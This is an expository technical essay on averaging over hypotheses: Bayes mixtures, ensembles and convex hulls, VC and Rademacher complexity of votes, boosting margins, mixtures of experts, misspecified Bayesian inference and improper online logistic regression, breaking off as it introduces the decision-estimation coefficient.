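# Mixtures, Ensembles and Averaged Values: When a Learner's Uncertainty Enlarges Its Hypothesis Space

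## What it means to average over hypotheses

Averaging over hypotheses is a way to predict, score or choose without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. The learner gives each hypothesis a weight and acts on the weighted average. Statisticians use such averages for forecasting, and engineers use them in classifiers, in agents that learn by trial and error and in training language models. An average can behave in ways that none of the individual hypotheses does. This can be the reason for averaging or a flaw in it, and a coin with two identical faces can illustrate both.

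Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and an observer who cannot inspect it thinks the two cases equally likely. The *hypothesis space*, the set of candidates the observer considers, has two members. The *prior*, the observer's probabilities before any data, is one half for each. To predict the first toss, the observer averages the probabilities of heads under the two hypotheses and gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. This is the same forecast as for a fair coin, although neither hypothesis assigns heads that probability. Suppose the coin then lands heads. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to that result, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The two-tailed coin had no chance of landing heads, so its weight drops to zero. The *posterior*, the observer's probabilities after the data, therefore gives all the weight to two heads, and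 the observer will predict heads on every later toss.

The general rule has the same two steps, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, write it as follows. Let w(ν) be the prior weight of a hypothesis ν, and let x be the data so far. The posterior weight w(ν | x) is proportional to w(ν) ν(x). The *Bayes mixture* ξ is the single predictor that averages all the hypotheses with those weights:

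ξ(next | x) = Σ w(ν | x) ν(next | x).

Multiplying these step-by-step predictions together gives ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), so the mixture's probability for a whole sequence is the prior-weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities for it. A sequence with probability zero under every hypothesis therefore has probability zero under the mixture too, despite the mixture's odd forecast of one half for the first toss.

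### One coin for good, or a new coin every toss

That guarantee depends on the coin staying the same. Imagine instead a bag with equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, and someone who draws a fresh coin before every toss. The first toss looks exactly as it did before. Over two tosses the cases come apart:

| | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
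| Two-tailed coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown coin, the same for both tosses | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| New coin drawn for each toss | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

Heads followed by tails is impossible under either hypothesis, and redrawing produces a mixed pair half the time.

In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) use an uneven version of the example to criticize the usual way of grading predictors. One agent believes that each toss independently has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. The other gives probability 2/3 to a coin that always lands heads and 1/3 to one that always lands tails. Both give heads a probability of 2/3 on a single toss, so grading them on single tosses can't distinguish them. But the first gives a run of five tails a probability of 1/243, while the second gives it 1/3.

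The same difference appears with less extreme coins. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) considers two coins that land heads 30% and 70% of the time. If you pick one at random and keep it, the long-run share of heads is either 30% or 70%. If you pick again before each toss, the long-run share is certain to be half. Redrawing also makes the tosses independent. QuantEcon's *Incorrect Models*, a lecture on Bayesian learning, gives the covariance of two successive draws as π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₂)² when the source is chosen once and kept. Here π is the probability of choosing the first source, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two sources. The covariance is zero when the source is chosen afresh for each draw. For the two-headed and two-tailed coins, with heads counted as 1, tails as 0 and each coin equally likely, the covariance is ¼ if the coin is kept and 0 if it is redrawn.

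The distinction also resolves an ambiguity in the term *convex hull*. The convex hull of a class M, written co(M), is the set of all weighted averages of its members, so what it contains depends on what counts as a member. If the members are probabilities for whole infinite sequences, the hull contains the coin that someone picks once and keeps, but not the coin redrawn for each toss, as Ramdas and colleagues warn. If the members are probabilities for a single toss, the hull of "always heads" and "always tails" contains coins of every bias, and tossing one of them repeatedly is the same as redrawing for each toss. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2022) uses hulls of single rounds. In its reinforcement-learning setting, a round is a whole episode of many steps, so the hypothesis stays fixed within an episode but may change between episodes.

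A learner can be wrong about which case it is in. With the two-faced coins, the mistake shows at the first change of face, because both hypotheses then have probability zero and Bayes' rule can't produce a posterior. With less extreme hypotheses, the rule still produces a posterior and so doesn't expose the mistake, which is arguably worse. QuantEcon simulates a learner who believes that one of two distributions produced all the data, when in fact each observation came from a fresh random choice between them. The learner nearly always becomes certain of whichever distribution is closer to the true mixture. The exception is one exact mixing proportion, about 0.31 in the lecture's example, at which the posterior swings back and forth forever. A second learner, whose hypotheses are the possible mixing proportions, converges to the right one.

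### Four things a learner can average

The coin observer averaged **predictions**. Even then, it matters whether the averaging is done item by item or jointly. Wen and colleagues describe a film recommender that can suggest two of four films to a user who is one of two types. One film pleases almost everyone of the first type and no one of the second, and another does the reverse, so each has an average appeal of 0.50. The other two are middling for both types and average 0.62. Ranking films by average appeal selects the middling pair, but the user has a more than 10% chance of disliking both. The polarizing pair almost certainly includes a film the user likes, whichever type they are.

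Exact posteriors are impractical to compute for most large models, so engineers often use an *ensemble*, a set of separately trained models whose outputs are combined. Dietterich (2002), in *Ensemble Learning*, writes its simplest form as a weighted vote, H(x) = w₁h₁(x) + … + w_K h_K(x), where each h is one classifier's answer, +1 or −1, and the sign of the sum is the ensemble's answer. Some ensembles roughly approximate a posterior, using a few models in place of infinitely many hypotheses.

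Averaging **environments** is a different operation, because an agent can react to what it sees. The standard model of an environment is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) defines an MDP by its sets of states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the average total discounted reward an agent earns by following it.

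Before every toss of a coin, an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or pass, winning 1 for a right bet and losing 2 for a wrong one. If the coin is two-headed, the best policy is to bet on heads from the start, and if it is two-tailed, to bet on tails. An agent that does not know which of these coins it has should pass once, watch the toss, and then bet on whatever came up. Passing would be a mistake if the agent knew the coin, and this policy requires memory of the first toss, which the other two do not. In the general form given by Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, each episode starts with a random draw of one MDP from the posterior, and that MDP stays in place until the episode ends. The agent never observes which MDP was drawn, so the combined problem is only partially observable even though each candidate MDP is fully observable. Learning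 theorists call such a problem a latent MDP.

**Reward scores** are simpler to average, provided the agent knows how the environment works and learns nothing more about the reward while it acts. A policy's value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it, so its average value under several reward functions equals its value under their average. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this linearity to prove that the best policy under uncertainty about the reward is the best policy for the posterior-mean reward. One ordinary MDP with no hidden state therefore replaces many. The mean reward can still favor an option that none of the candidate reward functions ranks first. For example, if one reward function scores three options 10, 0 and 6, and another scores them 0, 10 and 6, the averages are 5, 5 and 6.

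In language-model training, the scores come from a *reward model*, a network trained on human judgments to rate responses. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. Developers who distrust a single reward model can train an ensemble and combine the scores by taking their mean or using a more cautious rule. If the members have a *shared error*, such as all overrating responses with the same flaw, the mean overrates those responses too.

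Finally, a learner can average **policies**, for instance when it imitates a person whose habits it does not fully know. Suppose one guide always walks on the left of a street and another always walks on the right. If the learner picks a guide at the start and follows that guide throughout, its expected value is the weighted average of the two policies' values, so it can never beat the better one. If it picks again at every step, it zigzags in a way neither guide would, and the values of the two policies don't determine its value. An imitator that uses the Bayes mixture updates its weights on its past steps, so it behaves as if it had picked one guide at the start.

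### What a blend can represent, and what it takes to exclude it

Dietterich lists three problems that averaging may reduce. A learner may have too little data to tell its hypotheses apart, so it risks picking a bad one. Its search may get stuck on a mediocre hypothesis because finding the best one takes too much computation. Or its hypothesis space may contain nothing close to the truth, in which case a weighted sum of hypotheses can express functions that no single hypothesis in the space does. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, argues that Bayesian averaging helps only with the shortage of data, though people often credit it with enlarging the hypothesis space too.

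Minka's example has three overlapping circles. A point belongs to the class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, and each hypothesis is that one particular circle marks the boundary. An equal vote among the three is always right. Bayesian averaging starts near that vote, but it weights each circle by the probability that it alone produced all the data. As examples accumulate, the weight concentrates on the circle with the fewest errors, and accuracy falls. Minka notes that the same would happen with error rates of 20% and 19.99%. He proposes changing the hypothesis space so that each hypothesis is a weighted combination of circles.

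McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, trace the cause to the quantity that a Bayesian posterior minimizes. Apart from a prior term that fades with more data, this quantity is the average of the members' prediction losses. Minimizing the loss of the averaged prediction would give a better predictor. For example, on tosses of a fair coin, the hypotheses of 30% and 70% heads each have an expected logarithmic loss of about 0.78 nats per toss, so any weighting of them has an average loss of 0.78. An equal blend of the two predicts 50% heads, and its expected loss is only 0.69. The paper proposes a posterior that minimizes the loss of the blend and stays spread over several hypotheses whenever spreading predicts better. *Duality and Error for Predictively Oriented Inference* (2026) constructs a case in which mixing predicts better than every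 single model, although no mixture matches the process behind the data.

An ensemble can either approximate a Bayesian average or enlarge the hypothesis space, depending on how its weights are set. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) treats an ensemble of separately trained neural networks as an approximate Bayesian average, which settles on one explanation as data grow. The paper considers this often desirable because a large network's hypothesis space is already so rich. Methods that fit the members and their weights jointly do enlarge the space.

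A larger hypothesis space can require more data, and the coin makes the amount easy to compute. An observer with only the two original hypotheses needs one toss. Suppose the observer adds a third, that someone redraws the coin before each toss with equal chances, and the coin actually has two heads. Each head then doubles the odds against the third hypothesis, so from equal prior weights it takes seven heads to pass 100 to 1. If the redrawing favors the two-headed coin 99 times in 100, it takes 459. Closing a richer class under mixing can be far more demanding. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) points out that learning from a wrong model as fast as from a right one generally requires a class that contains all its own mixtures. For ordinary regression with bell-shaped noise, that would mean allowing noise distributions that mix any number of bell curves,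 which the paper dismisses as impractical.

### Two senses of "rule out"

"Ruling out" a blend can mean *excluding a mixture as a candidate truth*, which is what the 459 tosses were for. Foster and colleagues explain why a learner may have to do this. An opponent who draws a new hypothesis at random each round produces data with exactly the same distribution as one unchanging mixture from co(M), so a guarantee against such opponents has to cover the mixtures too. When the random choice happens only once, there is nothing to exclude. Ramdas and colleagues note that a test which wrongly rejects each fixed coin at most 5% of the time also rejects any mixture in which the coin is chosen once at most 5% of the time, because each sequence from such a mixture comes from a single coin.

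The phrase can also mean *excluding behavior to which the learner's mixture still gives some probability*. Before the first toss, the observer gives tails a probability of one half, even if the coin has two heads. Cohen and colleagues find the same in an imitator facing an unfamiliar situation. It must give real credence to actions that the person it imitates would never take, because its data do not exclude them. More data from familiar situations may not help, since hypotheses that agree on everything seen so far keep their relative weights.

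How much this matters depends on what the mixture is used for. A common safeguard in RLHF penalizes a policy for its *KL divergence* from an imitative base policy, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). If a machine always produces tails, its divergence from the observer's mixture is log 2, or about 0.69 nats with the natural logarithm, whether it runs for one toss or a million, because the mixture gives a probability of one half to every toss landing tails. Its divergence from the two-headed coin is infinite. A policy can therefore have a small KL divergence from a cautious imitator and still behave nothing like the person being imitated.

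Different parts of this subject call for different kinds of evidence. Mathematicians can prove how large a convex hull is and how many observations it takes to exclude its members, but these results are guaranteed to hold for a large neural network only if it satisfies their assumptions. A constructed problem such as the coin can show that an effect is possible, though not how common it is. Experiments with trained models measure how often an effect occurs and how large it is for the models and tasks tested. When the hypotheses are value systems, meaning complete rankings of outcomes by how good they are, no observation reveals which one is right, so there is no error rate to measure. Philosophers and economists instead use thought experiments and theorems about which conditions a combined ranking can satisfy together.

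## Theorems on prediction: what votes and averages can represent

A vote among classifiers can label data in ways that none of the individual classifiers can. The two standard measures of a class's richness seem to give conflicting results for such combinations. The VC dimension of the class of votes can grow with every voter added, while the Rademacher complexity of the class of weighted averages is no greater than that of the original class, however many classifiers are averaged. Both results are theorems, and classifiers on a line are enough to show why they are compatible.

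### Three stumps and four points

A *decision stump* on a line labels every point on one side of a cut +1 and every point on the other side −1. The cut can be anywhere, and either side can be the positive one. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labeling them +1 or −1, some member of the class produces that labeling. The *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Stumps shatter two points but not three, because no cut produces + − +. Their VC dimension is therefore two.

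Now let three stumps vote, with cuts at a₁ < a₂ < a₃ and the middle stump facing the other way:

| | Left of a₁ | a₁ to a₂ | a₂ to a₃ | Right of a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign(x − a₁) | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −sign(x − a₂) | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| sign(x − a₃) | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Sum of votes | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The majority gives − + − +, which no single stump can produce. Moving some cuts past the outermost points, or reversing all three stumps, produces every other labeling of four points, so majorities of three stumps shatter four points. They cannot shatter five, because an alternating labeling of five points changes sign four times and a majority of three stumps can change sign at most three times. By the same argument, majorities of T stumps, for any odd T, can shatter T + 1 points but no more. With no limit on T, majorities of stumps shatter every finite set of points on the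 line, so their VC dimension is infinite.

For a general class of VC dimension d, weighted votes of T members have a VC dimension of at most order dT log(dT), a bound that Rushing (2025), in *Peirce in the Machine*, takes from a standard textbook. By Sauer's lemma, the class produces at most (em/d)^d labelings of m points. A choice of T members therefore produces at most (em/d)^(dT) combinations of labelings, and varying the weights on each combination gives at most (em/T)^T labelings. The number of labelings from votes is at most the product of these two bounds, which grows only as a power of m. Shattering m points takes 2^m labelings, which exceeds that product when m is of order dT log(dT).

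### The same class, measured by how well it fits noise

*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class can fit random labels. Fix m points x₁, …, x_m, toss a fair coin to give each one a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the function in the class F that agrees best with those labels. The complexity is the best agreement, averaged over all the coin tosses:

R(F) = E[ sup_{f ∈ F} (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

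A class that can match every labeling scores 1, and a single fixed function scores 0. Stumps on four points can match 8 of the 16 possible labelings. For each of the other 8, the best stump gets three points right and one wrong, for an agreement of ½, so the average over all 16 labelings is ¾.

The convex hull of the stumps, meaning all their weighted averages, also scores exactly ¾. For any given labels, the agreement is a linear function of f, and a linear function attains its supremum over a hull at an extreme point, which here is a single stump. Written out for an average of stumps hⱼ with weights wⱼ:

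(1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ(xᵢ) = Σⱼ wⱼ [ (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ hⱼ(xᵢ) ] ≤ maxⱼ (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ hⱼ(xᵢ).

Nothing in the argument depends on stumps, so R(co(F)) = R(F) for every class F.

The three-stump vote shows why this doesn't contradict the VC result. Its average output on the four points is −⅓, +⅓, −⅓, +⅓, so its agreement with − + − + is ⅓, lower than the ½ of a single stump that gets one point wrong. Taking the sign of each average raises the agreement to 1. VC dimension counts labelings after this step, while the hull theorem concerns the averages before it. Majority votes of three stumps, unlike their averages, have a Rademacher complexity of 1 on these points.

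An average of stumps that represents a complicated pattern must come close to zero at some points. Each stump makes one jump of size 2, so the average can rise and fall by at most 2 in total along the line. Each change between −θ and +θ uses 2θ of that total. An average that alternates in sign k times and stays at least θ away from zero at every point must therefore have θ ≤ 1/k. This limits θ to ⅓ for three alternations, which the three stumps achieve, and to 0.01 for a hundred.

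*Boosting Simple Learners* (2020) uses this trade-off to define a measure of richness, the γ-VC dimension. This is, in effect, the largest number of points that averages from a class can label in every possible way while staying at least γ from zero. At γ = 1 it is the ordinary VC dimension. For stumps on the line, it is 2 at γ = 1 and 4 at γ = ⅓. For a class of VC dimension d, it can grow no faster than about d/γ², and classes differ in how close they come to this bound. Stumps in many dimensions, each cutting along one coordinate, have a VC dimension only logarithmic in the number of dimensions. *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (2026) proves that the richness of their votes can still grow polynomially with the number of dimensions.

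### Why a thousand trees beat five

The theory of margins came out of a puzzle about *boosting*, a way of building a vote one classifier at a time. In AdaBoost, its best-known form, each new classifier trains on data reweighted to emphasize the examples on which the current vote does worst. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, ran AdaBoost with decision trees on a data set of letters. A single tree misclassified 13.8% of the test examples. After five rounds, the vote misclassified none of the training examples and 8.4% of the test examples. By round 1,000 it contained more than two million tree nodes, yet its test error had fallen to 3.1%.

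An earlier analysis by Freund and Schapire measured complexity by the number of voters and predicted that test error would eventually rise. The 1998 paper instead uses the *margin* of each training example. With two labels and weights that sum to one, this is the weight of the voters that get the example right minus the weight of those that get it wrong. In the letter experiment, about 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5 at round 5, and none did by round 100. The training error was zero throughout, so the extra trees raised these low margins without changing the number of training errors.

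The paper proves a matching guarantee. For m random training examples and a class of VC dimension d, with probability at least 1 − δ every weighted vote satisfies, for every θ > 0,

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + O(√[(d log²(m/d)/θ² + log(1/δ))/m]).

The bound does not depend on the number of voters. The proof draws N classifiers at random according to their weights in the vote. If the full vote has a wide margin θ on an example, this small sample will almost always agree with it, and the chance of a discrepancy shrinks exponentially in Nθ². For a finite class H and m examples, the proof uses N = (4/θ²) ln(m/ln|H|). With a million classifiers in H, 100,000 examples and a margin of ½, N is about 140, however many voters the original vote had. A vote with wide margins is therefore in effect a small vote, and the VC count for small votes applies to it.

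The hull theorem leads to a similar result more directly. For a fixed θ, the test error is at most the share of margins below θ, plus (2/θ) times the Rademacher complexity of the hull, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√m. The hull has the same complexity as the base class, so this bound also does not depend on the number of voters. The factor 1/θ comes from rounding the average to a label.

Schapire and colleagues also explain why boosting widens margins. If every classifier has a weighted training error of at most ½ − γ, then for any θ smaller than γ, the share of training examples with margin at most θ falls exponentially with the number of rounds.

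Margins therefore predict the shape of the experimental curves, which the number of voters does not, but they are much worse at predicting the actual error. With 100,000 examples, a million candidate classifiers and every margin above ½, the 1998 bound on the error is still about 11%, and according to the paper the bounds start to be meaningful only with tens of thousands of examples. There is also evidence that margins are not the whole explanation. Leo Breiman, another pioneer of voting methods, altered AdaBoost's votes to maximize the smallest margin, and test error rose more often than it fell. On one data set of 351 examples, it rose even though every margin had increased. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound is too loose to be useful with so few examples, but something besides the margin clearly affected the error.

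Later papers have tightened the bounds. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) proves that a majority vote among three large-margin classifiers, each of which may itself be a vote, has an expected error that matches the theoretical lower bound. *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (2026) derives a new guarantee for AdaBoost when it runs for at least ln(n)/γ² rounds, where n is the number of examples and γ measures how much better than chance each classifier does.

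### Averaging over models or searching their combinations

The VC and margin bounds hold for every weighting of the voters, however the learner arrives at it. In practice, whether a learner ever uses the enlarged hypothesis space depends on how it chooses the weights. In Minka's example with three circles, the hull contains the perfect classifier, but Bayesian model averaging does not use the enlarged space because its weight concentrates on a single circle as the data grow.

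Bayesian model averaging quickly concentrates its weight on the most accurate classifier. *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination* (Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, 2011) works out the usual weights for two classifiers on 100 examples, one 95% accurate and the other 94%. The first gets 17 times the weight of the second. With 1,000 examples and the same accuracies, the ratio would be more than two trillion to one.

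Minka's remedy was to make each combination a hypothesis, and Monteith and colleagues tested it. They trained ten decision trees and gave each a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3. Every possible assignment counted as one hypothesis, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 hypotheses. They then averaged over these combinations by Bayes' rule. Across 50 data sets the mean accuracies were:

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
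| One decision tree | 82.37% |
| Bayesian averaging over ten trees | 81.64% |
| Bagging (equal votes of trees trained on random resamples) | 82.79% |
| Boosting | 83.62% |
| Bayesian averaging over combinations of the ten trees | 83.93% |

Ordinary Bayesian averaging did worse than a single tree. Four of the 50 data sets account for about two thirds of the gap between it and averaging over combinations, so the gap is less general than it appears from the means. But a test based on ranks, which ignores the size of the differences, also found averaging over combinations significantly better than both ordinary averaging and a single tree. The small lead of averaging over combinations over boosting was not significant. The experiment supports Minka's diagnosis that Bayes' rule works well enough for choosing combinations when its hypotheses are combinations. It gives much less reason to prefer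 the Bayesian version to boosting, which already searches the enlarged space more crudely.

### Experts with a gate

Ensembles usually give each model the same weight on every input. A *mixture of experts* lets the weights depend on the input, through a *gate* trained along with the experts:

h(x) = Σ Gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x),

where fᵢ is the prediction of expert i and Gᵢ(x) is the weight it gets on input x. Many large language models contain components of this kind. Rushing asks why mixtures of experts often predict better than Bayesian averages, despite the optimality theorems in favor of Bayesian methods, and answers that they have a larger hypothesis space.

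His theorem concerns the extreme case in which the gate sends each input to exactly one expert. If n experts on the real line all come from the same class of VC dimension m, and shifting any member of the class left or right gives another member, then the mixtures have a VC dimension of at least nm. For example, if the line is divided into three intervals, each with its own stump, each stump can shatter two points within its interval, so together they shatter six. A majority vote of three stumps shatters only four.

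For stumps this is a real separation, but the theorem doesn't establish one in general. The upper bound for votes of n members is of order nm log(nm), so votes could be as rich as the theorem guarantees mixtures to be. The theorem also doesn't limit how the gate divides the inputs, so a mixture's richness can come entirely from its gate. If one expert always answers + and another always answers −, a gate that can send any point to either of them can produce every labeling. A fair comparison would also have to count the gate's complexity.

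Rushing also ran experiments with points generated on either side of a polynomial curve in the plane, raising the polynomial's degree to make the task harder. He compared mixtures of two to four logistic regressions, with the gate using two at a time, to Bayesian averages over logistic regressions. A logistic regression predicts the probability of a label and, used as a classifier, draws a straight boundary. The two methods did about equally well when a straight line was enough to separate the labels. On harder data, the Bayesian averages did only modestly better than chance, while the mixtures stayed accurate, though the one with only two experts lost some accuracy.

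The outcome is not surprising, since a few straight pieces can approximate a curve that one straight line can't. In a companion experiment on predicting numbers, averaging added no new functions to the class, because the average of several straight-line predictions is another straight line. Rushing grants that the two methods make "an apples-to-oranges comparison" and that the advantage would probably disappear if the Bayesian learner had the right models.

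*Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging* (Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei, 2025) offers some support for that concession. Its method keeps a fixed set of models and uses Bayesian reasoning to estimate which one is right for each input, so a model's weight can vary from input to input. In tests that included data on cancer treatment and credit-card fraud, the method predicted more accurately than both fixed-weight methods and existing methods with input-dependent weights. A Bayesian learner can evidently have a gate too, if its hypotheses are about which model to use for which inputs.

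### When every hypothesis is wrong

One guarantee for Bayesian averaging survives even if no hypothesis is true. Because the mixture's probability for a data sequence is a weighted sum, ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), it is at least as large as any single term. Taking logarithms gives, for every hypothesis ν and every sequence x,

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log ν(x) + log(1/w(ν)).

The left side is the mixture's total logarithmic loss, the usual penalty for giving low probability to what happens. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most 13.8 nats, however many observations there are. The inequality holds without any assumption about where the data come from.

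The posterior may not settle on the best hypothesis, because the mixture might instead keep its loss low by blending poor hypotheses into a good prediction. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, by Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen, describes when this can happen. A model class is *misspecified* if it doesn't contain the true distribution. The misspecification is "benign" if the member closest to the truth in KL divergence is also the closest point in the class's convex hull, and "bad" if some mixture of members is closer. In the bad case, the Bayes mixture can predict better than every member, and the posterior can stay spread over members that are individually far from the truth. If a class contains all its own mixtures, any misspecification is benign.

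Their main example generates each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, x is drawn at random between −1 and 1, and y is pure noise around zero. On tails, the point is exactly x = 0, y = 0. The learner fits polynomials of degree up to 50, and its only false assumption is that the noise is equally large everywhere. The best prediction is y = 0 for every x, and the prior gives this flat line plenty of weight. After 100 data points, about half of them exactly on the correct line, the Bayesian learner nevertheless predicted a wiggly curve. Without the exact points, its predictions were good.

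The exact points cause trouble because they make the true noise zero at x = 0 while it is large elsewhere, a pattern that no single hypothesis can express. A mixture of many wiggly polynomials can express it, because the polynomials nearly agree at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere, so their combined prediction is narrow at zero and spread out everywhere else. The mixture therefore gets a better logarithmic score than the flat line. Grünwald and van Ommen call the effect *hypercompression*, because a lower logarithmic loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. The average of the polynomials is still a bad guess for y. In related experiments from a longer 2014 version of the paper, the squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis until the learner had seen some 100 examples.

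A learner can be slow to identify the better of even two hypotheses. The 2014 version considers the hypotheses that a coin lands heads 20% of the time and 80% of the time, when the true rate is 60%. The 80% hypothesis is closer to the truth, but after 50 tosses the evidence fails to favor it about one time in ten. If the true rate were 80%, this would happen less than one time in 10,000. In a large hypothesis space, many bad hypotheses could fit the data well by chance, and usually at least one does.

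The proposed repair is to learn more slowly. With a *learning rate* η, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to the power η. At η = 1 this is the ordinary Bayes' rule, at η = 0 the learner ignores the data, and at η = ½ a hundred observations count roughly like fifty. Grünwald and van Ommen show that, for a small enough η, the new posterior is the same as an ordinary posterior for a different class of hypotheses that does contain the truth, so it can concentrate where it should.

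A learner that picks the η at which its *mixture* would have predicted best will tend to choose values near 1, where hypercompression inflates the score. The paper's method, SafeBayes, scores each η by how well a *single hypothesis* drawn at random from the posterior would have predicted, so blending can't improve the score. In the polynomial example, it chose η ≈ 0.4 and predicted well.

The evidence for the problem and the repair is mostly experimental. The paper tests finite classes and finite samples, so it does not prove that the posterior would never settle, although Grünwald and Langford had already proved that it never settles in a more artificial classification problem. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) extends the theory to a wider family of models, provided that extreme observations are rare enough, and gives real data sets on which lowering the learning rate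 improves predictions substantially. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplementary material that some failures under misspecification persist at every learning rate.

With SafeBayes, Grünwald and van Ommen want the posterior to concentrate on the best single member, whereas the predictively oriented posteriors of McLatchie and colleagues stay spread out whenever the blend predicts better. The right choice depends on the use. The blend is better for a forecaster graded by logarithmic loss, but the polynomial example shows that it can badly mislead someone who wants the average outcome at each x or an accurate estimate of the size of the errors.

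### A case where leaving the class provably helps

*Proper* learners must predict with a member of their hypothesis class, while *improper* learners may use any prediction rule. In logistic regression, improper learners can provably do much better. In each of n rounds, the learner sees a list of d features x, states a probability for a yes-or-no outcome, and then observes the outcome. Each hypothesis has a weight vector w of length at most B and predicts "yes" with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)). The learner's *regret* is its total logarithmic loss minus that of the best single w in hindsight. A large B allows very confident hypotheses, which incur a large loss when they are wrong.

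Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Logistic Regression*, compare proper methods with one that averages the predicted probabilities over all w, weighted by how well each w has done so far. The last column is a calculation for d = 10, B = 20 and a million rounds, ignoring constant factors:

| Method | Order of the regret bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Online gradient descent (proper) | B√n | 20,000 |
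| Online Newton step (proper) | d·e^B·log n | 67 billion |
| Averaged probabilities (improper) | d·log(Bn) | 170 |

Elad Hazan and colleagues proved in 2014 that once B is of order log n or larger, every proper learner can be forced into regret of order √n, so the difference isn't due to loose analysis of the proper methods.

The lower bound does not apply to averaging because averaged predictions can fall outside the class. Take one feature and two hypotheses, w = 0 and w = 50. At x = 0.2 they give "yes" probabilities of 50% and nearly 100%, which average to 75%. The average stays near 75% up to x = 1, whereas any single hypothesis that gives 75% at x = 0.2 must give more than 99% at x = 1. The regret bound comes from the same property of logarithmic loss as the guarantee for Bayes mixtures. The total loss from averaging probabilities exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most the log of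 one over that hypothesis's weight, and for a continuous class the corresponding bound is of order d·log(Bn).

Foster and colleagues point out that their algorithm is an instance of Bayesian model averaging, the method that fails on Minka's circles. The two results are compatible because the regret bound compares the average with the best *single* hypothesis. The average can match that hypothesis with little regret because it spreads its weight across hypotheses until the data clearly favor one. The bound does not guarantee that the average will find the best combination of hypotheses.

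The advantage also depends on the data being misspecified. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (2023) notes that the lower bound for proper learners relies on misspecification, and that the length of w has a very different effect when a logistic model did produce the data and the aim is to recover its weights. An improper predictor may be useless for recovering those weights, since it need not produce a w.

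Computation is another obstacle. The averaging algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its inventors say it is not practical. *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020) gives an algorithm that predicts from outside the class with less computation. Before each prediction, it refits w with the new example included twice, once with each possible answer, which restrains overconfident predictions. It doesn't average over hypotheses, so averaging is one of several ways to leave the class.

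### What the worst case leaves out

A VC bound holds for every distribution of data and does not depend on how the learner searches, which makes it safe but often uninformative. A class of votes may contain a good classifier that no practical algorithm finds, and a class rich enough to fit pure noise may still generalize well when the data have a simple pattern. Margin bounds are more informative because they use the margins achieved on the actual training data. They still assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so a wide margin on familiar inputs does not guarantee accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

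Regret bounds drop the assumption about distributions, but they only measure the learner against the best hypothesis in its class. A regret of 170 nats over a million rounds means the learner predicted almost as well as that hypothesis, which is useless if the hypothesis is bad. The bounds also compare the two on the same sequence of outcomes, which is reasonable for a weather forecaster, whose forecasts don't change the weather. But an agent that acts on its predictions affects what it sees next, and its added loss from facing a mixture can then be far more than logarithmic.

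## Theorems on learning by acting: the cost of facing mixtures

A learner that acts gets feedback only on the actions it takes, so it must sometimes give up reward to gain information. This can make learning exponentially harder under a mixture when the environment itself keeps switching between hypotheses. The added difficulty can be far smaller when the environment is fixed and only the learner is unsure about it.

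### Regret now, information for later

In each of T rounds, the learner makes a decision π, then receives a reward between 0 and 1 and perhaps other observations. In a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, each decision is which arm to pull, and the reward is the only feedback. In a Markov decision process (MDP), each round is an episode, the decision is the policy to follow during it, and the learner sees every state it passes through.

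A model ν gives the probabilities of all this feedback for each decision. Let f_ν(π) be the average reward of π under ν, and let π_ν be the decision with the highest average. If ν* is the true model, the learner's *regret* is the reward it loses by not making the best decision every time:

Regret = Σ_t [f_ν*(π_ν*) − f_ν*(π_t)].

Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, introduced a measure of how large this regret has to be. Their *decision-estimation coefficient* compares the models in a class M with a reference model ρ, which is the learner's current guess:

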